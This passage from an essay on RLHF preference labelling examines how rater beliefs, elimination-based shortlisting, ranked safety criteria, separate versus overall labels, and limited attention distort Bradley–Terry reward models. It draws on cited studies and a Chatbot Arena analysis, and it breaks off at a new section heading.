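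### Raters who judge for someone else

Most of this debate concerns people who choose for themselves. A rater usually judges answers for other people, which weakens the case for deferring to the rater's choices. A shopper who stops looking early saves time and accepts the risk of a worse product, but when a rater stops early to save time, the user may get a worse answer. Shortlisting can therefore be sensible for the rater and still make the labels a poor guide to the user's welfare.

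Thoma's case for a high burden of proof is also somewhat weaker for labels. It rests on deference to people's own views about what is good for them, whereas a label is often a view about what is good for someone else. A developer who discards a careless label isn't being paternalistic towards the rater, so it seems reasonable to require less evidence of a mistake. Users, rather than raters, now need protection from paternalism, because a developer might discard labels that accurately reflect what users want in the belief that they should want something else.

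Instructions widen the gap between the rater's ranking and the user's welfare. When annotators follow written priorities, as NVIDIA's did, their labels reflect how they understood the guidelines, even if they pay perfect attention. An annotator who loves detail could follow the guidelines faithfully and produce a ranking that fits neither their own taste nor that of a user who shares it.

Raters may also judge something other than the two answers they are shown. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with two recorded routes for a self-driving car: a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one well away from it. The car drives the cliff road perfectly in the recording, so a rater might reasonably prefer the shorter route. But a car trained on that label may copy the driving imperfectly and go over the edge,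 in which case passengers would have been better off if the rater had chosen the longer route.

Two raters can therefore want the same thing for passengers, watch both recordings carefully, and still give opposite labels because they disagree about how well the trained car will drive. To test whether such beliefs affect labels, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. One first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The instructions explained that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car.

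People whose introductory video showed the car crashing favoured cautious driving more than people whose video showed it driving well. The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video. The final analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers they were extremely confident about, so it doesn't show how beliefs affect hesitant raters.

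Because the groups were random, the difference in labels is more likely to come from lower trust in the car among people who had seen the crash than from greater concern for safety. An analyst who took the labels as a direct record of values would attribute it to concern for safety. Correcting for attention would not remove the difference, since people can watch both clips in full and still disagree about what the car will do next.

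Raters with accurate beliefs about a system's behaviour should usually give better labels. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a grid with cliffs while moving at random half the time. It scored −7.4 on average when the simulated labeller knew about the random moves, and −8.5 when the labeller assumed there were none. The researchers suggest showing raters representative examples of the system's current behaviour, but warn that a developer could manipulate the labels by showing only the system's successes.

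Pooling labels also raises the question of whose preferences the scores represent. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that a reward model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects an implicit rule for combining their preferences, not the preferences of society. Rawat also presents a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that, when a reward model's scores are a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard Bradley–Terry fit can score an answer above one that every rater prefers. This can happen even if all the raters read everything and know exactly what is good for the user.

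## When one criterion rules out an answer before the comparison

A rater can read both answers in full without comparing them overall. If one answer is clearly riskier, the rater may reject it for that reason alone, without considering which is more useful. The label then reflects only risk. Measuring attention would not reveal this, because the rater paid full attention to both answers.

### Elimination, then choice

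Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), set out the standard economic model of this behaviour, the rational shortlist method. The chooser has an elimination criterion and a selection criterion, and applies them in the same order to every menu:

shortlist = the options that no other option on the menu beats on the elimination criterion

choice = the shortlisted option that no other shortlisted option beats on the selection criterion

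A cautious investor might drop any portfolio that is too risky compared with the others on offer, then pick the remaining one with the highest expected return. This two-step method differs from ordinary preference maximisation only when the elimination criterion leaves some pairs of options unranked.

When a rater chooses between two answers, only one criterion decides. If the elimination criterion ranks one answer above the other, the rater chooses the higher-ranked answer regardless of the selection criterion. Otherwise, both answers reach the shortlist and the selection criterion decides. A pairwise label therefore records the result on one criterion, but not which criterion it was.

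### Three answers in a circle

Suppose a rater sees three answers, x, y and z, with risk levels of 5, 3 and 1. Answer x is the most helpful, followed by y and then z. The rater drops any answer at least 4 points riskier than another on the screen, then picks the most helpful of the rest.

| Menu | Dropped for risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | none | x |
| y, z | none | y |
| x, z | x | z |
| x, y, z | x | y |

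The pairwise choices form a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x. If the three choices are equally strong, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, because each answer wins one pair and loses another. The scores then predict an even split in every pair, even though the rater follows a clear rule and picks y when all three are available.

Manzini and Mariotti get the same pattern from an arbitrator who first drops any allocation if another would make someone better off and no one worse off, and then picks the fairest of the rest. They call this an entirely reasonable way to decide. Circles are also common in experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite a 1991 study by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64% of participants produced at least one circle among three options. But a circle doesn't prove that someone eliminated an option, since people can also produce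 one by overlooking options or wavering between them.

The choice from all three answers shows which pair the elimination criterion decided. The rater picks x over y when those are the only answers, so something must have removed x from the larger menu. Only z could have done so, because y loses to x in a pair. Since y survived in the larger menu with x present, x doesn't beat y on the elimination criterion, so the rater must pick x over y on the selection criterion.

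The same pairwise choices would support different conclusions if the rater picked another answer from the full menu:

| Choice from x, y, z | Elimination criterion | Selection criterion | Conclusion under the attention-filter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | z beats x | x beats y | y is better than z |
| x | y beats z | z beats x | x is better than y |
| z | x beats y | y beats z | z is better than x |

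The last column differs because the attention-filter model explains the same change in choice differently. The rater picks y from the full menu but x once z is removed, which under that model shows that y is better than z. y might also be better than x, since the rater could have overlooked y when only x and y were available. Under the shortlist method, the choice changes because z was keeping x off the shortlist.

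The conclusions in the top row are compatible, because the ranking x, y, z satisfies both. But an analyst can infer whether x is more helpful than y only by assuming that the rater eliminated x and didn't overlook something.

Both models fit every row of the table, so these choices can't show which model is right. Choices could distinguish the models if a rater picked A over B and A over C, but picked B from all three. No rational shortlist method can produce this pattern, because neither B nor C beats A on either criterion, so nothing could remove A. An attention filter can produce it, because the rater might overlook A when there are three answers on the screen.

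Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit the shortlist method exactly when they pass two tests. First, someone who picks an option from each of two menus must also pick it from the combined menu. Second, someone who picks steak when the only other dish is fish, and again when a long list of pizzas is added, must not pick fish when only some of those pizzas are added. Every possible set of pairwise labels is consistent with both tests, so pairwise labels alone can't rule out that a rater is using a shortlist method.

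### What choices reveal about the two criteria

Manzini and Mariotti showed which choices fit the method, but left open how much an observer could learn about the criteria behind them. Dutta and Horan (2015), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, answered that question with two rules:

- Option a beats b on the elimination criterion if the chooser picks b from some menu, and adding a makes them pick a third option.
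- Option a beats b on the selection criterion if the chooser picks a from a menu containing both, but picks b after other options join that menu.

Dutta and Horan prove that these rules recover everything shared by all pairs of criteria consistent with the choices. Each rule requires a choice among at least three options, so we can't infer anything about either criterion from pairwise labels.

In the example, we can confirm from the rules that z beats x on the elimination criterion and x beats y on the selection criterion, but neither rule applies to the choice of y over z. Perhaps y is more helpful than z, or y eliminates z. If y eliminates z, z would still eliminate x in the same round, leaving only y.

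To determine when the criteria are unique, Dutta and Horan consider only "minimal" pairs of criteria, in which the selection criterion never ranks two options that the elimination criterion already ranks. There is exactly one minimal pair when the two rules together account for every pairwise choice. The example fails this condition because the choice of y over z could come from either criterion. In one of their examples with four options, choices from two three-option menus show which criterion produced four of the six pairwise choices. The choice from the full menu then identifies the criterion for one or both of the remaining two, depending on which option the person picks.

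Even when the minimal pair is unique, choices do not fully reveal the selection criterion. Because z always eliminates x first, the chooser would make the same choices whether they found x more or less helpful than z. Labels therefore may not show how useful a rater found an answer that another answer eliminated.

A further assumption can sometimes fill this gap. *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Choice* (Horan, 2016) assumes that both criteria are transitive, so that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. In the example, z eliminates x. If y eliminated z, it would have to eliminate x too, but the rater picks x over y. So the rater must have chosen y over z for its helpfulness. Since x is more helpful than y, and y is more helpful than z, x must also be more helpful than z. This gives us the rater's whole helpfulness ranking, even though the rater never compared x and z on helpfulness. Transitivity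 seems a reasonable assumption for helpfulness, but the conclusion about x and z depends entirely on it.

Shortlisting also affects Bernheim and Rangel's cautious welfare rule. The rater never picks x when z is available, so the rule ranks z above x, but it leaves x and y unranked because the rater picks each of them from some menu containing both. Dutta and Horan prove that, in general, when the rule is applied to every menu, it includes every comparison on the elimination criterion and none of those that choices reveal about the selection criterion. This is appropriate if the elimination criterion expresses a value, but not if the rater only wanted to save time.

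### Rules that an answer either breaks or doesn't

The choices in the example form a circle because the rater reacts only to large differences in risk. With many safety rules, an answer either breaks the rule or doesn't. Under such a rule, every safe answer beats every unsafe one, and helpfulness decides between two safe answers or two unsafe ones. These choices never form a circle, because they follow a single ranking with all the safe answers at the top.

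Labels that follow a single ranking are easier to fit but harder to interpret. Dutta and Horan show that any division of that ranking between the two criteria explains the choices equally well. The elimination criterion could account for every comparison, or the selection criterion could. Even with choices from every possible menu, a developer could not tell whether a safe answer won because it was safe or because it was more helpful. As in the attention-filter model, only inconsistent choices are informative.

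The developer can solve much of this problem by recording whether each answer breaks the rule. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer, and raters follow the rule strictly. Those 30 labels reflect safety and the other 70 reflect helpfulness, but the developer can't tell them apart without the record.

### Ranked criteria in labelling instructions

Developers sometimes tell raters which criterion should come first. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys public documents on six families of language models from five companies. The clearest early example is InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who followed both instructions could therefore prefer a helpful but harmful answer when labelling training data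 and reject the same answer in evaluation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, includes part of its evaluation guidelines. If two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user. If this wasn't clear from the task, they marked a tie.

*SEAL* (2024) gives a complete rule of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and used these marks to mimic a human labeller who puts helpfulness first. Two answers can have sixteen combinations of marks. Helpfulness decides the label in eight, harmlessness decides it in four, and the other four are ties. Putting harmlessness first would change the label in only two combinations, where one answer is helpful but harmful and the other is harmless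 but unhelpful. A dataset with few such pairs would contain little evidence of which criterion came first.

The SEAL team attributes this order of priorities to Anthropic's 2022 work, but Chalkidis found no guidance on priorities there. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels in separate projects and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the two terms themselves. Meta also collected the two kinds of preference label separately for Llama 2, but it told the people who wrote example answers to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response.

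Newer documents are less informative. Chalkidis found no order of priorities for labellers in OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and its successors, or in the documents on Google's Gemini and Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. He judges that safety seems to take priority over helpfulness in all the models, but found no detailed discussion of the question. Companies may still give raters an order of priorities without publishing it.

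Guidelines published in 2025 differ in how they treat safety. NVIDIA's annotators put helpfulness first and skipped unsafe prompts, so they rarely needed a safety rule to choose between two answers. For *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 3 and had to ignore safety. A detailed answer could score well even if it raised ethical concerns, while a bare refusal scored 0.

Another option is to combine criteria without letting any of them eliminate an answer. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) scores each answer between 0 and 1 on several safety rules and averages the scores. An answer that does badly on one rule can make up for it on another, which is impossible under a strict order of priorities.

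### One overall label or one per criterion

A developer can ask raters about safety and helpfulness separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full set of instructions should win on helpfulness and a refusal should win on harmlessness.

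The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" on the harmlessness labels. Comparisons alone can't show whether an answer is safe, because the safer of two answers may still be dangerous. The team therefore used the safe and unsafe marks to set a zero point for the cost, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. They then trained for a higher average reward while trying to keep the average cost under a limit. If the average cost exceeds that limit, the penalty for harm increases automatically.

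Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference for answers from their first round. Crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of these overall labels, compared with 69.00% of the separate labels for helpfulness and 66.53% of those for harmlessness. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A system trained on the overall labels became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the system trained on the separate labels.

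Differences in how raters weigh the criteria could explain the gap in agreement. Two people may agree that A is more helpful and B is safer, yet give opposite overall labels. But higher agreement on the separate labels doesn't prove that they are more accurate.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, repeated the comparison on three base models, with separate and overall labels for the same pairs of answers. The table shows how often the trained system beat its untrained version:

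| Base model | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. These gains are useful but fairly small, and harmlessness barely differed for Alpaca1. Earlier, *BeaverTails* (2023) also found that training on a combined ranking gave worse results, which the researchers attributed to ambiguity in the labelling task.

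It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the labels. The systems with separate labels also had the safe and unsafe marks, and a method that adjusted the penalty for harm during training. Dai and colleagues also tried combining the two scores with seven fixed penalties, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one. So the training method probably explains part of the advantage. The three projects also come from closely connected teams, so independent replications would be more convincing.

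This evidence also lacks a comparison between separate labels and overall labels collected under a strict rule such as "safety first". The raters who gave the overall labels had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness for themselves. A strict rule might remove much of the disagreement, but separate labels would still be needed to record how helpful raters found the unsafe answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses separate labels, with one reward model trained on general helpfulness comparisons and another on experts' safety comparisons for hostile prompts. *Safe RLHF* had both kinds of label for every pair, but these two datasets cover different prompts, so a developer can't use them to see how the criteria conflict on the same pair.

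Separate labels also leave the developer to decide how to combine the scores. Dai and colleagues wanted to keep every answer below the harmfulness limit, but limited the average instead because the stricter version was hard to train. An average can stay below the limit even if a few answers are very harmful, whereas a rater who eliminates unsafe answers would reject each of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained system will meet even the average limit.

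### Instructed rules and raters' own shortcuts

A developer who writes the elimination rule knows what it is and can often check which answers break it. A rater's private shortcut, such as dropping the longer answer, can produce exactly the same labels without the developer knowing about it. Asking separate questions helps with the developer's rule but may do little about the shortcut, because the rater can drop the longer answer before comparing the answers on each question.

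Raters may also find it hard to judge the criteria separately. Dai and colleagues learned from their annotation team that crowdworkers might struggle with criteria that researchers had artificially separated, so they wrote two guides with explanations and examples. Ji and colleagues told annotators to judge safety independently of helpfulness, and to judge helpfulness by accuracy first, then by how informative the answer was and how well it followed the user's instructions. But the annotators could see GPT-4's analysis and each answer's safety label while they compared the answers, so some may have marked an unsafe answer down on both criteria.

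One of the dataset's published examples fits this suspicion. A user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response describes paying through an intermediary, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The labels favour the warning on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators may have thought that a lawyer would serve the user better, or that the bribery advice was poor. Or they may have judged helpfulness by safety, in which case both labels measure safety.

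The way developers choose raters can also make it harder to tell whose priorities the labels reflect. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), OpenAI selected raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. Such raters may apply the researchers' priorities without a written rule telling them to, and someone who reads only the guidelines would mistake those priorities for the raters' own.

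A developer could test which labels depend on the instructions by giving two random groups of raters opposite priorities. When one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, labels that depend on the instructions should differ between the groups. Labels that stay the same must have another cause, which might be a shortcut, a firmly held value or a failure to read the instructions.

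## What a reward model learns when attention is partial

A rater can read both answers in full, apply no elimination rule, and still miss an important difference between them. Suppose two answers about a medicine are similar, but A gives the right dosage and B gives ten times that amount. A rater without medical training may find them about equally good and pick A only slightly more often than B. The models so far can't describe this rater, who considered both answers but saw only part of the difference between them.

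Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* deals with this case. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model's use of log odds but assumes, for each pair:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference between the scores a rater would give the two answers if they had taken in everything relevant and judged by the developer's intended standard. Attention is zero or more and can differ from pair to pair. The default covers anything that favours one answer regardless of its merits, such as position or format. With no default and attention of 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

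### Close pairs and hidden differences

If a pair of answers has a true gap of 0.2 and attention is 1, the log odds are 0.2 and raters pick the better answer 55% of the time. A pair with a true gap of 2 and attention of 0.1 has the same log odds, and so the same 55% rate. Xing calls the first pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry fit gives both a score gap of 0.2.

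For the close pair, this is correct, and a mistake would matter little because either answer is acceptable. For the hidden pair, the reward model barely penalizes a dangerous dosage, so training on its scores does little to discourage such errors. Xing argues that the comparisons that matter most for safety are often like the hidden pair, because a subtly misleading answer can be fluent, well laid out and confident.

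Economists have long known about this ambiguity. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces it to Block and Marschak, who wrote in 1960 about a man who sometimes picks one of two objects and sometimes the other. He may have trouble perceiving how they differ, or he may find them almost equally desirable. Block and Marschak called these "perceptibility and desirability" and worried that records of choices could not separate them.

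Raters may also split evenly because they have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a forced choice can hide uncertainty, and that raters may judge answers with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever aspect stands out most.

### Why a sensible rater might miss things

Xing's equation is based on rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in economics and that Matějka and McKay applied in 2015 to choices between separate options. A person who doesn't know which option is better can learn more before choosing, but learning takes effort. In the theory, the amount of learning is how much the person's choice depends on the facts, and each unit of learning takes the same effort. The person learns the amount that maximizes the expected benefit of the choice minus the effort.

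Suppose a rater knows that one of two answers is better by 2 points but has no idea which. If gathering each unit of information takes effort worth 1 point, the rater does best to read carefully enough to be right 88% of the time. If it takes effort worth 10 points, the rater does best to read only enough to be right 55% of the time. Attention in Xing's equation is 1 divided by the effort per unit of information, in points, so it is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

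A paid rater's payoff depends on the job's incentives, which may have little to do with how an answer affects the user. On this theory, a rater who gains nothing by catching a wrong dosage has no reason to check the dosage.

The theory also explains part of the default, because someone who expects A to be better before reading will lean towards A. But Xing derives the equation exactly only for the odds of a choice given the actual facts, and only for a rater who finds it worth learning something. Elsewhere, Xing assumes the equation, using the theory as motivation, and the later results depend on that assumption, not on whether raters really optimise.

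### Distortions that leave the scores consistent

Suppose answers A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. If attention is 0.5 for every pair and there are no defaults, the log odds are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 reproduce these log odds exactly. Uniformly low attention therefore shrinks the scores without changing their order. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answers would keep the same ones. In reinforcement learning, smaller scores would count for less against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the developer could adjust that penalty.

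Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log odds if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

The scores can be wrong even when the labels pass this test. Suppose C sounds so confident that it gets a bonus of 1.2 in every comparison. The log odds still add up to zero around the circle and nothing in the labels looks wrong, but C, the worst answer, now has the highest fitted score, at 1.2, compared with 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

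Uneven attention to different features of an answer can have the same effect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a study of how robots learn from demonstrations, allows for people who attend to some features and neglect others. Suppose a correct dosage is worth 3 points and a friendly tone 1 point, but raters pay so little attention to the dosage that they give it only a tenth of its proper weight, while giving tone its full weight. A correct dosage then adds 0.3 points to the fitted score and a friendly tone adds 1, so a friendly answer with the wrong dosage beats a curt answer with the right one. These scores are consistent because raters undervalue the dosage by the same factor in every pair. In Xing's equation, the mistake would count as a default in favour of the friendly answer.

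### A better answer with a lower score

Attention can also vary from pair to pair in ways that no set of scores can reproduce. In Xing's example, the true scores are again 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B and C might share a layout that makes C's mistakes stand out beside B, while A's layout is so different that raters struggle to compare it with either.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Labels for the better answer | Share predicted by the fit |
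|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A, C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B, C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Most raters pick the better answer in every pair. But the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, and no set of scores can fit them exactly unless they add up to zero. A Bradley–Terry fit still returns scores, which are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B when C is set to 0. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better and most raters chose it over B.

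When every pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 labels per pair, A wins 60 times against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 times against A but 88 against C, for a total of 128. B scores higher than A because B's advantage over C is easy to see.

Xing states the result for small log odds, where the fit is close to ordinary least squares. If A's log odds are one unit against each rival and B's are five units against C, the fit looks for scores a and b, with C at zero, that minimise:

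(a − b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4, so a is 8/3 and b is 10/3. This fit is a projection, meaning that of all the patterns a set of scores can produce, it is the one nearest to the given log odds. Collecting more labels makes the estimates settle more precisely on these values.

The projection also depends on how often each pair appears. With the percentages in the table, A would rank first if the developer collected twice as many labels comparing A with B as for each of the other pairs. A sampling decision can therefore change a reward model's ranking even though no rater has changed their mind.

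Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version that doesn't require small log odds. Bradley–Terry training always finds the scores whose predicted choice shares are closest to the real ones, weighted by how often each pair appears. They checked this on artificial data that no scores could fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error between the learned scores and their theoretical values fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The error in the predicted choice shares fell only from 10 to 7 percentage points, compared with a fall from 7 to 3 points on data that scores could fit.

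A developer who knew about the problem could try to design the sampling to avoid it, but *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that with win-or-lose labels, good sampling design no longer guarantees that the fit recovers the part of the data that scores can represent.

The same failure can have causes unrelated to attention. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with two robot control programs. One succeeds completely 70% of the time and otherwise fails, while the other averages 85% progress on the task. The first wins about 70% of their direct comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it higher no matter how much data there is. Each comparison is correct but records only which program did better, not by how much.

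The projection can still be useful as a summary. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) estimates a similar projection of the log odds because that projection gives every language model a well-defined score even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

### What ordinary labels can't separate

Choosing a better statistical model might seem to solve the problem, since the percentages in the three-answer example do show that something is wrong. Xing proves that it can't in general, because the labels depend only on the sum of the default and the attended gap. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the log odds are 0.4, and all of these explanations fit:

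| Default towards A | Attention | True gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, B is the better answer. With any number of pairs, an analyst can propose any true scores and attention levels, and some set of defaults will make them fit the observed percentages exactly. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not rule out any row of the table. A Bayesian prior could favour one row, but that preference would come from the prior rather than the labels.

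If raters have no defaults, the more popular answer in each pair is always the better one, and only the size of the gap remains unknown. In the three-answer example, a developer who ignored the percentages and looked only at which answer won each pair would get the correct order, A, B, C. The reversal in this case therefore comes from the Bradley–Terry fit, not from the labels. But this method works only if there are enough labels per pair to establish a majority and raters do in fact have no defaults. Showing each answer equally often on the left and the right stops position from favouring either one overall, but it doesn't stop raters from defaulting to longer or more confident answers.

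Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, proves that researchers can also use choices to separate how people value options from their cost of information, if one observed factor changes only the known payoff, another changes only the cost of information, and neither is related to people's unobserved tastes. Wang applied the method to workers choosing tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the posted reward changes the payoff and a clearer description makes a task easier to assess. On average, workers took up 2.62% of tasks at the estimated cost of information. The model predicts that this would rise to 8.90% if that cost were halved and to 12.87% if it were zero.

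Wang's result doesn't contradict Xing's, which concerns labels collected without such variation. For AI answers, the cost of information is easy to vary, for example by highlighting the sentences where two answers differ. The reward is harder to vary because no change improves every answer by a known amount, which is also why it was hard to find a price for an answer.

### How many labels a hidden difference needs

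Even a developer who knew the level of attention would pay heavily for its being low. Suppose there is no default, and the developer only wants to know which of two answers is better. If α is the highest acceptable chance of getting this wrong, Xing shows that the number of labels must be at least:

4 × (1 − 2α)² ÷ (attention × gap)²

For a 5% chance of error, the numerator is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. If attention times gap is 0.2, as it is for the hidden dosage, the developer needs at least 3.24 ÷ 0.2² = 81 labels on that one pair. If attention doubles, the minimum falls to about 20.

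No method can do better than this bound. The best available method for labels of this kind is majority vote, which does worse than the bound and needs about 270 labels in the first case and 67 in the second. Developers usually collect only a few labels per pair, and with three, the majority would favour the right dosage 57% of the time.

A pair of options close in value needs just as many labels if its product of attention and gap is the same, but mistakes about it do little harm. A developer who sees a 55–45 split doesn't know which kind of pair it is, and may reasonably decide not to collect another 200 labels.

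Low attention also undermines a common way of reducing the number of labels needed, which is to collect more of them on pairs that divide raters evenly. In the Bradley–Terry model, labels on those pairs are the most informative about the score gap. But if raters are divided because none of them can see the difference, their labels are close to coin tosses. When the log odds are small, the information in each label is proportional to the square of attention, so a hundred labels at attention of 0.1 give about as much information as one at attention of 1.

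Xing extends the bound to whole rankings using Fano's inequality, a standard result from information theory. Suppose all 24 rankings of four answers are equally likely at the start, and attention times gap is at most 0.2 for every pair. A developer then needs at least 117 labels to find the right ranking 95% of the time, even if they choose each comparison based on all the earlier results.

### Looking for cycles in Chatbot Arena

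Xing tested the prediction about cycles on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two language models. The public dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. Xing then kept the largest group of models linked by these comparisons, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

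The measure was the cyclic share, which is the share of the variation in log odds that no set of scores could reproduce. It is 31% in the three-answer example and was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Some of the 4.2% would arise by chance, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and used them to simulate 2,000 datasets of the same size. The simulated datasets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%. In 95% of them it was below 3.5%, and in fewer than 1% it reached 4.2%.

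This is good evidence that no single score per model explains these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Using the best scores instead of the actual vote shares loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, where a vote on an evenly matched pair carries 1 bit. More than half of that loss may be sampling noise. No single cycle of three models stood out, so the evidence comes only from the total. Xing also derived a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the cycles, and it gave a close estimate of 0.0038 bits.

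The result held when Xing changed the minimum to 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side, and the probability of getting such a result by chance rose to 6%. Adding pairs with few votes removed the effect. Xing plausibly suggests that the ties dilute the signal. But a voter might also record a tie after missing a hidden difference, so leaving ties out may discard some of the most relevant votes.

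Disagreement could also produce the cycles without any inattention, because the votes pool many people and prompts. If one voter ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) mentions this as one reason the Bradley–Terry model can fail even when each person is consistent. The Arena data compare models rather than single answers, so a model that is good at code and poor at poetry could produce cycles in the same way.

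Cycles may reflect what careful people value. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, attributes them to comparisons in which different attributes dominate. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that people agree broadly on qualities like truthfulness but trade off style and brevity differently from pair to pair, and it builds a model that keeps the cycles as part of the preference. If so, a developer who removed the cycles as errors would lose information about what people value. Cycles caused by inattention should become less common when the same people judge the same pairs with more time or help, but the Arena votes don't allow that comparison.

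Cycles in the log odds also do not always make the winners go in a circle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that this happens only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that scores can represent. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a circle of winners among three weaker models in Arena data, but GPT-4 still beat every other model in the selection, so a developer who only wanted the best model would have found it.

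### Judging the angle of a bar

Nobody knows the true gap between two Arena replies, so Xing's second case study uses a task with a correct answer. In an experiment that Tavares, Perona and Rangel published in 2017, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters varied the difference between the bars from zero to three steps and recorded response times and eye movements.

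People's choices followed the shape that Xing's equation predicts, but their sensitivity varied sixfold. For a one-step difference, these figures imply that the least sensitive person chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Sensitivity here reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention.

Differences between people can become differences between pairs when different people label different pairs. Suppose answers A, B and C again have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the least sensitive person compared A with B and A with C, while the most sensitive compared B with C, a Bradley–Terry fit would give A and B almost the same score. Even this extreme split barely reverses their order, and attention in Xing's three-answer example varies tenfold. Large distortions are therefore possible, but they seem to require attention that varies greatly and happens to be high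 for the wrong pairs.

Response times gave more information than choices about how much the bars differed in their distance from the target. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. A single response time gave 0.035 bits about the size, as people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This is small compared with the maximum of 2 bits for four possible sizes, but it adds up over many trials.

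People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing that bar, almost as much as a one-step difference in quality. Xing treats this as an example of a default, but acknowledges that people may look longer at a bar because they have already decided to choose it.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to labelling, where response times depend heavily on reading. A rater who misses a wrong dosage may also decide quickly, because nothing seems to need checking. A method that treats quick decisions as a sign of a large gap between the options would then classify a difference the rater missed as an obvious one.

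### Partial attention and all-or-nothing attention

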